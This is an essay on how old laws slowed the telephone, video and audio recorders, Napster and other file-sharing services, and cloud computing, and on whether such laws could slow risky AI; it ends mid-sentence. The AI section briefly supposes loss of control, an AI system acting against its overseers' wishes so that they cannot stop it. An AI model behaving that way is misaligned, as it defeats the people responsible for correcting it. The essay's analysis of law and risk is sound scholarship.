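# Old laws that slowed new technologies, and whether they can slow risky AI

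## How a law written for something else reaches a new technology

Lawmakers seldom have a statute ready for a new technology. Until they write one, courts and officials apply existing law, meaning statutes, regulations and court-made rules that predate the technology or were made for another purpose. Existing law has at times delayed a new technology, changed its design, or closed the first companies that sold it. It now affects artificial intelligence (AI) through long-established areas such as copyright and product safety. It is an open question whether existing law could slow the more dangerous kinds of AI.

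The British telephone is an early example. The *Telegraph Act 1868* empowered the Postmaster General to acquire and run the country's electric telegraphs, and an Act of 1869 gave him a monopoly on transmitting telegrams. The state paid nearly £11 million for the private networks. Parliament had defined a telegraph broadly, as any apparatus for sending messages by electric signals, though the only such apparatus then in use sent Morse code as clicks. The telephone arrived in 1877. According to BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008), a company using Alexander Graham Bell's patents had 250 subscribers on three London exchanges by January 1880. Exchanges were offices where operators connected customers' lines. A rival company used Thomas Edison's patents, and the Post Office took it to court.

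The Edison Telephone Company of London argued that Parliament could not have legislated about a process nobody had yet invented. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported this defence in an affidavit, *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*. He had once written a very general definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and he swore that he "did not in any way contemplate including such an instrument". The judges rejected the defence on 20 December 1880, in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*. Mr Justice Stephen accepted that nobody supposed the legislature had telephones in mind, but held that it had used "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He reasoned that the telegraph Acts gave powers and duties to companies that sent information by electricity along wires, and that it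 would be absurd to make those depend on the kind of signal.

A telephone company now needed the Postmaster General's permission to operate. But the companies held the patents, so neither side could do without the other, and on 1 January 1881, twelve days after the judgment, the Post Office granted a licence for 31 years. The companies paid the Post Office a tenth of their gross receipts, could offer service only within a few miles of the town centre, and could not open call offices for non-subscribers (Kay, 2015, *Troublesome telephony*). The ruling also affected newer devices. By 1888 the owners of one, the Writing Telegraph, wanted a Crown licence too (Hansard, 27 April 1888). When an MP asked ten years later whether a telephone counted as a telegraph for anything besides the monopoly, the minister quoted the judgment and called its words "very wide" (Hansard, 22 March 1898).

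Chander (2017), in *Future-Proofing Law*, calls this "accidental proscription", a kind of regulatory collateral damage. The result is accidental only on the lawmakers' part. Parliament had no view about telephones in 1869, but the Post Office had a strong one, because the telephone threatened the expensive telegraph network it had just taken on. An incumbent (an established business or profession that a new technology threatens) or an official deliberately uses an old law for something the lawmakers never considered.

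### Four routes

In the telephone case a court stretched an old category, and agencies do this too. When the company Oxitec wanted to release a genetically modified mosquito in Florida, it had to deal with federal rules on new animal drugs. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, explain the difficulty with a classroom example in which somebody builds a houseboat in a world with separate rules for houses and boats. A judge may apply both sets of rules, choose one, or decide that neither fits. How people describe the problem is partly tactical, since calling the houseboat an overlap helps those who only want the old rules clarified, and calling it a gap helps those who want a new law.

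Courts often decide whether an old law covers a new technology by looking at the law's purpose. In *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords held that a 1990 licensing statute covered cloned embryos, even though it defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete" and cloned embryos are never fertilised. But a definition can also exclude a technology. When Tesla launched its Autopilot software in 2015, California already had rules for autonomous vehicles, though its statute covered only technology able to drive without active human control or monitoring. Tesla's cars needed a driver to monitor them, so, as Chander explains, they appeared to fall outside the statute. In *Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change*, Mandel concludes more generally that older categories may not fit a dispute about something new.

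Under a permission rule, nobody may carry on an activity until an authority allows it, so anything the rule doesn't mention is unlawful by default, and nobody has to stretch the rule to cover a new technology. Some local laws in the United States might have made small delivery robots illegal on pavements in this way. Starship Technologies, a robot maker with most of its operations in Estonia, lobbied for new laws, and five states passed them in 2017. Chander reports that a Wisconsin legislator arrived at that state's 80-pound limit by doubling the weight of Starship's robots, which is about 40 pounds. The new laws suited Starship better than its competitor Marble, whose robots were too heavy for four of the five states.

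Permission rules put the burden of changing an activity's legal status on the newcomer. If the activity is instead lawful until someone shows harm, the burden falls on the people it might hurt, who are often many, scattered and badly organised. Crootof and Ard think lawmakers usually choose between these defaults without noticing. Permission rules also depend on the authority finding out who has not asked for permission. Many American controls on biotechnology are conditions on government grants, and the law professor Lisa Ikemoto, whom Chander cites, points out that amateur biologists who take no grants may escape them.

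When private parties sue, the remedy matters most. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can end a service outright. Ordinary damages compensate for a loss the claimant has proved, and a rich enough defendant can treat them as a cost of business. Statutory damages are a sum the legislature fixes for each violation, and the claimant need not prove any loss. In US copyright law they can reach $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, which, as Crootof and Ard note, is more than the median home is worth in many parts of the country. At that rate, a service that copies a thousand works could owe up to $150 million, unless it has a defence such as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Congress set these penalties with established firms and deliberate bootleggers in mind, and did not anticipate machines that would let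 everyone copy.

An old law can sometimes slow a new technology without anyone winning a case. Investors, suppliers and insurers may avoid a business while it is unclear whether its product is legal or who will pay if it hurts someone. The two British telephone companies merged in May 1880, seven months before the judgment. Kay attributes the merger partly to pressure from the Post Office and partly to the fact that neither company had a good transmitter and receiver of its own. According to BT Archives, the suit also worried the public about the status of the network. This is the hardest of the four routes to document, because a firm that never starts leaves no court record.

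### What "slowed" can mean

A law can slow a technology in several senses. It can delay an invention or prevent it altogether. The law of war bans weapons that cause needless suffering, and Crootof and Ard observe that such a broad ban discourages states from investing in designs that might fall under it. A law can also delay sale, as with British call offices, which had to wait until 1884. Or it can reduce the number of firms. By 1894 the National Telephone Company was the only private telephone company left in Britain, though its patents probably contributed as much to that as the licence terms did.

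Companies may also move work abroad. Oxitec ran trials in the Cayman Islands, Panama, Malaysia and Brazil before it turned to Florida, but that order does not prove that American rules were the reason. A company may instead change its product. Aereo built a new system for carrying television broadcasts to exploit what it took to be a loophole in copyright law.

When a law leads people to relocate or redesign a technology, the danger may remain or get worse. The military lawyer Charlie Dunlap argues, in a passage that Crootof and Ard discuss, that the ban on non-lethal chemical weapons in war has pushed armies towards lawful weapons that are more destructive.

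These are all claims about what would have happened otherwise, so each needs a comparison with another country that had a different law, a related technology that the law didn't restrict, or the same place before and after the law changed. The conclusion can depend heavily on which comparison is used, as in the case of the telephone. In 1977 the historian Charles Perry argued that government policy had delayed the telephone in Britain, and many later writers repeated his claim. He seems to have been implicitly comparing Britain with the United States.

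Kay disputes the delay, arguing that early telephones were expensive and hard to use. Until 1891 a telephone subscription in most towns cost between £15 and £20 a year. The youngest telegraph boys in London earned about the same, seven shillings a week or £18 4s a year, and could also carry parcels. In 1881 a Leeds solicitor complained that he could reach nine out of ten of the people he wanted faster by going to see them than by telephoning.

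The evidence from before and after 1884 is mixed. When the Post Office dropped the local limits that year, the companies quickly built lines between towns, which suggests that the old terms had been holding them back. Yet London had no line to Birmingham until July 1890. The Post Office's own exchanges needed no licence and paid no royalty, but in March 1892 they had only 4,691 subscribers' lines between them, against 23,585 for the National Telephone Company at the time of its 1889 merger. This is weak evidence that the licence terms hardly mattered, because the private companies held the key patents until 1890 and 1891 and the Post Office had a telegraph business to protect. The ruling probably delayed long-distance lines and public call offices by about four years, and price and poor equipment probably explain much of the remaining delay.

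### Risky AI, development and deployment

"Risky AI" refers to two dangers. One is misuse for mass harm, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. The other is loss of human control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Both are very different from the harms that most existing law addresses, such as film piracy or unsafe products.

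The risks also arise at different stages. Development means building and training an AI model, and deployment means offering it to users. Much existing law applies at deployment, because that is when there are customers, injuries and people with a reason to sue. An order that keeps a model off the market may do a lot to reduce misuse. It does much less about a model that gets out of control during training or while its maker is using it in-house, and nothing about one that a thief has already copied. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the order has to come before release because no court can recall the copies.

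Legislators have tried to write law for the development stage. California's S.B. 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to assess the risks and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, collects the objections. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complained that the bill targeted people who build models instead of people who misuse them. Others feared that the threat of liability would stop developers from sharing models openly.

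A more technical objection was that the bill's thresholds would become outdated. The bill covered only models that met both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the price of a training run large enough to meet the computing threshold could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Powerful models would then have fallen outside the law as they became cheaper to train.

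Broad wording in old laws is an advantage here. The definition of a telegraph had no cost threshold, and it covered a device that its drafters could not have described. But nobody wrote those laws to address the danger in question. Whether existing law applies to development at all, and to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) in particular, depends on which rules happen to be in force and who has a motive to use them.

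### Four questions for each case

An old law's effect on a new technology depends largely on who can stop the technology. That may be a regulator, a court at the request of one aggrieved owner, or nobody in particular. For the telephone, it was a single official, the Postmaster General, who could have refused every licence but chose to sell them.

How fast that person can act matters nearly as much. The Post Office began its legal action towards the end of 1879 and won in December 1880. By then the telephone companies had opened exchanges in London and seven other cities.

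People spend money and form habits around a practice while its legality is still in doubt, and this reliance makes a late ban costly and unpopular. Crootof and Ard quote David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, as saying that by the time a technology's harms come to light, it may be "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely hard. Britain had few telephone users in 1880, and most of them were businesses, so the telephone companies had little of this reliance to protect them.

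In 1884 Parliament, the newspapers and the telephone companies pressed the Postmaster General, Henry Fawcett, to rewrite the licences, and he did so without changing the statute. Parliament did not distinguish the telephone from the telegraph in legislation until 1951.

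## The video recorder and copyright, 1976 to 1984

Americans had bought millions of home video recorders by the time the US Supreme Court decided whether companies could lawfully sell them, whereas Britain's telephone companies had few customers when judges ruled against them in 1880. The Japanese company Sony introduced one of the first home video recorders, the Betamax, in 1975. It had its own tuner and a timer, so an owner could tape one channel while watching another, or tape a programme while at work. Sony advertised it for "time shifting", which means watching a programme after its broadcast.

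Two film studios, Universal and Walt Disney Productions, sued Sony in federal court in Los Angeles in November 1976. They owned the copyright in many of the films and series that stations broadcast, and copyright law gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies. Universal's parent company, MCA, was preparing to test-market a videodisc system, and Universal might also have wanted to keep the Betamax from capturing the market first, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case*. American companies generally preferred discs that could be played but not recorded on, because film producers would then control every copy.

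The studios asked for nothing from the people who taped programmes. They sought money and an injunction against Sony under contributory infringement, a doctrine developed by judges under which a person who helps someone else infringe copyright can also be liable. At the second of the case's two Supreme Court hearings, transcribed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1983), Sony's lawyer, Dean Dunlavey, read out what the studios' lawyer, Stephen Kroft, had told the trial judge. Kroft had asked for an order to stop Sony making the machines. He also wanted to recall those already sold and "disembowel them" so that they could no longer record broadcasts.

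The studios also sought statutory damages of $250 for every programme each owner had taped, as Dunlavey told the U.S. Supreme Court justices at the first hearing of *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1983). The trial concerned only 32 recordings, which come to $8,000 at that rate. If a million owners had each taped one Universal film, the damages would have been $250 million.

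The trial judge ruled for Sony on every point in October 1979. The studios' own survey had found that about three-quarters of owners used the machine for time shifting at least half the time, and the studios admitted they had suffered no actual harm so far. The judge wrote that an injunction would be "an extremely harsh remedy".

### Sales while the case ran

An appeals court reversed that ruling in October 1981. It held that home taping could not be fair use because the viewer made nothing new with the copy. It also held Sony liable because people bought the machine mainly to copy television, nearly all of which was under copyright. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose a remedy, told him to reconsider an injunction, and suggested that a continuing royalty might do instead. No injunction against the recorders was ever in force. Sony took the case to the Supreme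 Court, and according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Home Video*, the courts took no action on the remedy in the meantime.

| Date | The case | Recorders in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Studios sue in November | About 30,000 sold in the year |
| 1979 | Trial; Sony wins in October | Fewer than a million in total, some 130,000 of them Betamax |
| 1981 | Studios win on appeal in October | 1.4 million sold in the year |
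| January 1983 | First Supreme Court hearing | More than five million owners |
| October 1983 | Second hearing | About 9.5 million expected in homes by the end of the year |
| January 1984 | Sony wins, 5 to 4 | |
| 1986 | | In half of all homes |

The museum is the only source for the annual sales figures. The two totals for 1983 come from Dunlavey, who had an obvious reason to stress how many people owned a recorder, but Kroft himself spoke of eight or nine million owners in October of that year.

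Because no court order was in force, the suit could slow sales only by making companies or buyers nervous, and few seem to have been. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Japanese factories made more than a million home recorders in 1978 and doubled their output each year until 1981. American firms such as RCA and General Electric sold Japanese machines under their own brands while the case was running.

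The United States was the largest export market for Japanese recorders from 1976 to 1979, but Europe took a larger share from 1980 to 1982. The lawsuit is an unlikely cause of this shift, since Sony had won at trial just before Europe moved ahead. Cusumano and colleagues link Europe's boom to the growing supply of pre-recorded tapes, which were probably easier to sell where viewers had fewer stations to choose from.

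The suit had some smaller effects. Sony toned down its advertisements once litigation began, and it had to promise its advertising agency in writing that it would cover any liability. Universal and Disney kept their films out of the pre-recorded market because, as Dunlavey put it, they were not going to help a technology they were fighting. Their refusal could have mattered a good deal, since cheap tape rental later did much to spread the recorder. But Twentieth Century Fox, short of cash, licensed its films to a Michigan entrepreneur, Andre Blay, in 1976. He began selling them on tape late that year, and the other studios gradually followed.

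Sony lost the market, though the studios had little to do with it. VHS, a rival format from the Japanese company JVC, overtook the Betamax in 1978, which Cusumano and colleagues attribute largely to JVC's success in recruiting other manufacturers. Because VHS was ahead, an injunction against Sony alone would have left the more popular machines on sale. Universal sued some 50 other suppliers only after it won on appeal.

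### The two holdings

On 17 January 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion contains two holdings.

The first is that taping a free broadcast at home to watch it later is fair use. American law tells judges to weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Stevens gave great weight to the fact that this taping was private and noncommercial. He held that in such a case the copyright owner must show that some harm is likely, and the studios had not. Copying a whole programme would normally count against the copier, but here the viewer "had been invited to witness" all of it free of charge. The ruling did not settle whether people could legally tape pay television or swap tapes, because the trial had left those practices out.

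The second holding concerns when the maker of a copying machine is liable for what customers do with it. Copyright law had no settled test, so Stevens borrowed one from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that have a substantial lawful use. A copying device, he wrote, "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax passed because time shifting was fair use and because many copyright owners were happy for people to tape their programmes. Officials from the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues had testified to that effect, as had Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. A Los Angeles educational station listed 107 programmes in its guide for spring 1978 and permitted some home taping of 62. Universal and Disney together supplied well under a tenth of what Americans watched, and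 Stevens thought it extraordinary that they could control the sale of a machine that other companies' viewers also used.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, objected to both holdings. He thought fair use existed to help people create new works, and that taping a film to watch a day later created nothing new. He accepted that the maker of a typewriter or a camera should not be liable for every misuse, but he thought Sony should be liable if nearly all the taping people actually did with the Betamax was unlawful. In Sony's own survey, sport made up only 7.3 per cent of recordings and entertainment shows more than 80 per cent. The trial judge had made no finding on what share of the taping was lawful, so Blackmun would have sent the case back for one.

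The disagreement matters well beyond television because it affects whether companies can know in advance that a product is legal. Under Blackmun's test, a company could not know until it saw what customers did with the product, and the answer might change from year to year. Stevens's test usually let a company know beforehand, but it may leave copyright owners with large losses and no claim against the seller. Picker (2013) points out in *Copyright and Technology* that the test ignores the value of the infringement a device makes possible, and that a firm need not design its product to limit infringement. Kroft had wanted a far stricter rule. He told the justices that one copyrighted show would be enough to make Sony liable if it knew people would tape it. When Stevens asked about photocopiers, Kroft conceded that, to be consistent, Xerox would be liable too.

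The rule later protected the makers of CD burners and DVD recorders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Betamax Legacy Plays On* (2004). It did not protect the file-sharing company Grokster, which had clearly intended its users to infringe, as the Disruptive Competition Project's *Justice Souter's Copyright Legacy* explains. AI developers now defend copying works for training as fair use, the doctrine behind the first holding, and Band (2026), in *Fair Use in the Supreme Court*, expects that question to reach the justices soon.

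### How close the studios came

The justices' private papers show that Sony nearly lost. According to Justice Thurgood Marshall's files, which opened after his death, a majority seemed ready to rule for the studios when the justices met after the first hearing in January 1983. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was in that majority, but she had difficulty with Blackmun's draft opinion, began working with Stevens, and eventually gave him the fifth vote for Sony. *Three Decades of Supreme Court Copyright Decisions*, by the copyright lawyer Jonathan Band (2026), draws on the files of eight justices and concludes that the outcome was far from inevitable.

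O'Connor's papers, which the Library of Congress opened in 2024, show that the Court almost declined the case. In May 1982 one of her clerks advised her to vote against hearing it. She was one of only four justices who voted to take it, the minimum required. Had she followed the advice, the appeals court's ruling against Sony would have stood. The Disruptive Competition Project's *The O'Connor Papers* reproduces her handwritten note from before the first hearing, in which she wrote that home use was "simply not a productive use", the position Blackmun later took in dissent.

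Even so, a win for the studios in 1984 would probably have made recorders more expensive but not taken them away. At the trial, when there were fewer than a million machines, Kroft had asked for a ban and a recall. By October 1983 he was telling the justices that Sony could pay a continuing royalty, which would leave existing owners undisturbed. Marshall, who voted for the studios, had asked him whether he thought owners would throw their machines away, and added, "If so, dream on." Seven years of sales had made a ban and recall impractical, even though four of the nine justices accepted the studios' legal argument.

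### Why Congress passed neither a ban nor a levy

Congress completely rewrote copyright law in 1976, just before the studios sued, but said nothing clear about home video taping. Stevens treated the problem as one Congress had never considered. In another memo in O'Connor's files, a clerk noted that Sony had been selling video recorders for commercial use since 1965, and that members of Congress seemed to have deliberately avoided the question so that the courts would have to decide it. If the clerk was right, the Betamax differs from the telephone, which Parliament could not have foreseen in 1869.

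Members of Congress introduced several bills on recorders while the case was in the courts, and none passed. The courts and Congress seem to have been waiting for each other. Justice O'Connor's first clerk wanted the Court to stay out because Congress was considering legislation, and the second expected a statute within two years. While the case was undecided, legislators could leave an unpopular choice to the judges. A ban would have angered millions of voters, and more each year as sales continued.

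After losing in court, the film industry made a milder request. It lobbied for a small royalty on blank tapes, arguing that taping harmed the studios. But by then the studios were making a great deal of money from the recorder. MCA reported the highest six-month revenue in its history in 1983, and by 1986 sales of video cassettes had overtaken box-office takings. Congress noted the industry's rising profits from tapes and refused the levy.

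### Digital audio tape

The music industry won restrictions on a similar product much earlier in that product's life. Digital audio tape, or DAT, was a cassette format that recorded sound as digital data, so a copy of a copy lost no quality. Japanese companies began selling it in Japan in 1987. Record companies threatened to sue anyone who brought it to the United States, and Sony did not begin selling home machines there until 1990. Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony within weeks. The music and electronics industries settled, and Congress enacted their agreement as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

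The Act required every digital audio recorder to include a system that let people copy an original recording but blocked copies of those copies. Makers and importers had to pay 2 per cent of the price of each recorder and 3 per cent of the price of blank tapes or discs, for distribution to the music business. In exchange, copyright owners could no longer sue over compliant recorders, or over consumers using them to copy music non-commercially. This was a new statute written for the technology, so only the earlier threat of a copyright suit counts as an effect of existing law.

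DAT found a use in recording studios and in backing up computers, but it failed in the home. Picker writes that copyright "perhaps" killed it, and the doubt is reasonable because the machines were expensive, most people were content to copy music onto ordinary cassettes, and Philips and Sony each launched another digital format for the home in 1992. Sony's, the MiniDisc, had the same control on copying and sold well in Japan, so the control alone cannot explain DAT's failure. The fee alone cannot explain it either, since the Act capped it at $8 for an ordinary recorder. The threat of litigation probably did more damage, because it delayed DAT in the American market by about three years. Record companies also released very few albums on DAT, and with no equivalent of Fox's deal with Blay, buyers had little to play except what they had copied themselves.

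## Napster and the file-sharing services that followed

The film studios never had an injunction in force against the video recorder, but record companies won one against Napster within eight months of suing, and that injunction closed the service a year later. Napster was a free program for finding and copying songs. Shawn Fanning, then a teenager, launched it with Sean Parker in June 1999. It handled songs in MP3, a format that compresses recorded music enough to send it easily over the internet.

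Napster's users kept the songs on their own computers, and the company's servers held no music. When a user went online, the program sent the names of their shared songs to Napster's servers, which combined the names from everyone connected into one searchable index. Someone looking for a song got a list of the users who had it, and the program then copied the file directly from one of their computers. Engineers call this direct exchange peer-to-peer.

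The index made Napster much easier to use than its rivals, but it also gave courts a way to restrict the service. One Californian company ran the index, so a judge could order that company to remove titles. The files would still be on people's disks, but nobody could find them through Napster. The index also made evidence easy to collect. After the band Metallica sued in April 2000, its lawyers delivered nearly 60,000 pages to Napster and said they had identified 335,000 people sharing the band's songs.

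### From lawsuit to shutdown

A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued on 6 December 1999, six months after Napster's launch. They relied on contributory infringement, as the studios had against Sony, and on vicarious liability, under which a business is liable for infringement that it profits from and could have stopped. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who heard the case in San Francisco, said it concerned "the boundary between sharing and theft".

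On 26 July 2000 Patel granted a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can make before trial if the claimant seems likely to win. It barred Napster from helping anyone copy the companies' music without permission. Two days later the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order while it considered an appeal, and the service kept growing. Verified use peaked at 26.4 million people worldwide in February 2001.

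The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that same month in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2001). It agreed with Patel that Napster was probably liable but thought her order was too broad because it made Napster solely responsible for keeping infringing songs off the system. Napster could see only file names, which users often got wrong. The record companies now had to tell Napster which files infringed, and Napster had to remove them and police its index as far as the system allowed. Patel issued a revised order in March 2001. Greene, in *Reconciling Napster with the Sony Decision and Recent Amendments to Copyright Law*, dates the end of unlimited free music to that month.

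Napster's filters did not satisfy Patel, and in early July 2001 the company switched off its network. She ordered it to keep file transfers disabled until it complied in full. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order too, but Napster never restarted the free service, and in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002) the court upheld both the revised injunction and the shutdown order. The record companies had refused Napster's offer of $1 billion over five years. Napster agreed to pay songwriters and music publishers $26 million but could not get licences from the major labels. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2002, and that November a software company, Roxio, bought its name and logos for $5.3 million.

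The evidence that copyright law closed Napster is very strong, because a court order stopped the service while millions of people were still using it. Napster charged nothing and might eventually have run out of money, but without the order it would not have shut down in July 2001.

Napster had nearly three times as many users worldwide as there were video recorders in American homes in late 1983, but having so many people rely on it did not protect it. Recalling the recorders would have meant collecting them from people's homes one at a time, whereas Napster's users all depended on servers that one company could turn off.

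### Why Sony's defence failed

Napster argued that its system, like the Betamax, had substantial lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit drew a line "between the architecture of the Napster system and Napster's conduct" and did not treat the design alone as proof of liability. Sony had no involvement in what buyers taped after it sold them a machine, whereas Napster ran its service every day, knew of specific infringing files on it, and could block them. A service that has such knowledge and does nothing cannot rely on the 1984 Betamax rule, though a seller without it can.

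Napster also argued fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case lists three uses that Napster called legitimate: sampling songs before buying them, getting at music users already owned on disc, and downloading songs that artists had agreed to share. The court held that none of these excused the service. People who taped a broadcast generally kept the tape at home, whereas Napster users who copied a song could also be offering it to millions of strangers. The studios in the Betamax case had not shown any harm, but the court accepted that Napster was hurting CD sales and the record companies' plans to sell music online. Napster also invoked the Audio Home Recording Act, the 1992 settlement over digital tape, but the court held that it did not cover downloading MP3 files.

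Eighteen copyright professors had urged the appeals court to reverse Patel. They thought she had misread the Sony decision, and that her order would force a redesign that defeated the purpose of peer-to-peer technology. If the record companies wanted copyright law to suppress new technologies, the professors wrote, they should ask Congress. The court instead applied doctrines that judges had developed long before online file sharing.

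### Services without an index

Napster had been vulnerable because it kept a central list of the files its users shared, and other programmers were already building networks in which no company held the whole list. On the Gnutella network, which appeared in 2000, each computer passed a search request to a few others, which passed it on. On FastTrack, which the programs KaZaA and Grokster used, the software picked some users' faster machines to act as temporary local indexes.

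A company that gave out such a file-sharing program could say that it did not know what any particular user was copying and could not stop it. Napster had lost its case on both points. If the company closed, the programs already on people's computers could still connect to each other. People could similarly keep using open-weight AI models they had downloaded, even if the developer closed.

Grokster and another distributor, StreamCast, won in the lower courts on this argument. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, in *MGM v. Grokster*. It held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. The justices took this rule from patent law, as Stevens had done with his test in 1984. Much of their evidence concerned the companies' efforts to attract Napster's former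 users. *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth* (Marks, 2013) quotes the Court's statement that these efforts showed "a principal, if not exclusive, intent" to bring about infringement. Grokster closed in November 2005.

LimeWire, a program that ran on Gnutella, lasted until 2010. A federal judge in New York found that it had marketed itself to people known to share copyrighted recordings and had tuned its features to help them download those recordings. In October she ordered the company to disable its software. By then LimeWire had been available for about ten years, compared with two for Napster. Because Gnutella had no central index, the record companies had to prove what the distributor intended, which took much longer than defeating Napster.

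The available figures for copying before and after Napster shut down in July 2001 measure different things. Before the shutdown, Napster peaked at 26.4 million users, and MP3 transfers made up as much as 61 per cent of external traffic on some college networks. In 2005, the Supreme Court said that people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the Grokster and StreamCast software and that users of the two networks shared billions of files a month. One person can download a program several times, so we cannot tell from these figures whether copying rose or fell. They are strong evidence that it continued on a very large scale. We do not know how much more copying there would have been if Napster had stayed open and free.

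### What investors told Carrier

The law may have kept some companies from starting. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, investigated this in *Copyright and innovation* (2012) by interviewing 31 company founders, chief executives and vice-presidents from technology firms, record labels and venture capital firms. He concluded that the Napster decision had reduced innovation, pushed file sharing underground and left a venture capital "wasteland".

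The interviewees described pressure that continued long after the injunction. One said that after the labels sued his service, which had several million users, it offered them whatever price they wanted, but they insisted on closing it. A senior label officer admitted to demanding advances so large that start-ups failed, according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*. Others said the labels had threatened to sue them personally, and one recalled being told that he would be unable to pay for his children's college.

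Such threats were credible because the potential damages were so large. In a review of Carrier's article, the online law journal Jotwell points out that a copying service may handle millions of works, which exposes it to billions of dollars in statutory damages. When the media company Viacom accused YouTube of infringing 160,000 works, the theoretical maximum in damages was $24 billion. YouTube's owner, Google, could afford to fight, but a start-up would usually have to give in.

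The interviews are good evidence of what these people believed but much weaker evidence of what the ruling caused. They took place in 2011 and 2012, about a decade after the events. Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) warns that some interviewees may have been settling scores, though its author largely believed them. The interviewees included Napster's former chief executive and Michael Robertson, whose company MP3tunes the labels had sued, but also Hilary Rosen, who had run the record industry's trade association. Rutgers University's *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012) discloses that a Google research award paid for the study. Google had an interest in looser copyright rules.

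Marks, general counsel of the same trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America, replied that digital music had flourished. More than 500 licensed services existed by 2013, ten times as many as a decade before, and American digital revenue had grown from under $200 million to over $4 billion in nine years. Venture capitalists had warned the Supreme Court that a ruling against Grokster would be devastating, he wrote, yet investment in media and entertainment then grew by more than half.

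That last figure refers to the share of all venture capital, which rose from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent. The dollar totals in Marks's footnote rose by about 40 per cent between 2004 and 2012. In his reply, also called *Copyright and Innovation*, Carrier (2013) objected that the category included films, televisions and sports facilities, so it showed little about digital music. He added that heavy investment in music companies in 2011 and 2012 was consistent with a lost decade before that.

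They also disagreed about what would have happened if Napster had won. Marks thought it would have had no reason to pay for licences. Carrier's interviewees, including some from the labels, believed that a defeat would have forced the labels to make a deal, with Napster paying an upfront sum and a monthly fee for each user. Napster's $1 billion offer doesn't settle this, because the company was losing when it made the offer. Marks's argument seems stronger for the period just after a Napster victory, when the company could have kept using the music for free.

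Picker thought it obvious that copyright affects innovation, and complained that Carrier said little about which rules would do better. He compared the length of copyright, companies' liability for their users' copying, and statutory licences, under which the law lets anyone use a work at a set price. He argued that a shorter copyright would hardly have helped Napster, since its young users didn't want songs that were 29 years old. A statutory licence would have changed more, because the owner cannot refuse permission. Congress had used such licences for piano rolls and cable television. Carrier answered that vague standards favour whoever can afford more lawyers, and that reformers should start with statutory damages and personal liability.

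Neither reply deals with the biggest difficulty, which is that Patel's injunction coincided with the collapse of internet shares. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) reports that venture investment of all kinds fell by almost 90 per cent between 2000 and 2002, and attributes this mainly to the fall in share prices. Investment in digital music would have fallen somewhat even if Napster had won.

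### The Cablevision ruling

Lerner and Rafert studied a ruling that instead went against copyright owners. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept each customer's recordings on the company's own servers. Television and film companies sued, and won in March 2007. In August 2008 the federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision, and lawyers took the ruling as protection for cloud computing, in which companies store or process customers' data on remote machines. Investors had worried that copyright owners would sue such companies over what their customers stored. Record companies had also sued Napster's investors themselves, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for a nine-figure total, by one estimate.

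The study covers venture investment in 243 cloud companies. For each quarter from 2006 to 2010, it calculates the share of all venture money for information technology that went to cloud firms in the United States and in the European Union, where the ruling had no force. It then tests whether the American share rose more than the European share after August 2008. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both places equally.

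The American share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more. Lerner and Rafert translate this and related estimates into between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years. Several checks support a real effect:

- Investment in internet companies in general did not show the same rise.
- The effect was clear among firms that store customers' files, and not statistically significant among firms that sell ready-made software.
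- It was larger in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding.
- Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent more than expected over the two days around the decision.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Average American cloud investment rose from $131.0 million to $184.7 million a quarter, an increase of about $540 million over ten quarters. Even the lowest estimate of the effect is larger than that, so it can be right only if American cloud investment would have fallen without the ruling. That is possible, because the financial crisis reached its worst point weeks after the ruling, but European cloud investment rose by 27 per cent over the same period. The comparison with Europe is also unreliable, because European cloud firms were receiving only $7.0 million a quarter before the ruling and a few deals could move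 the average.

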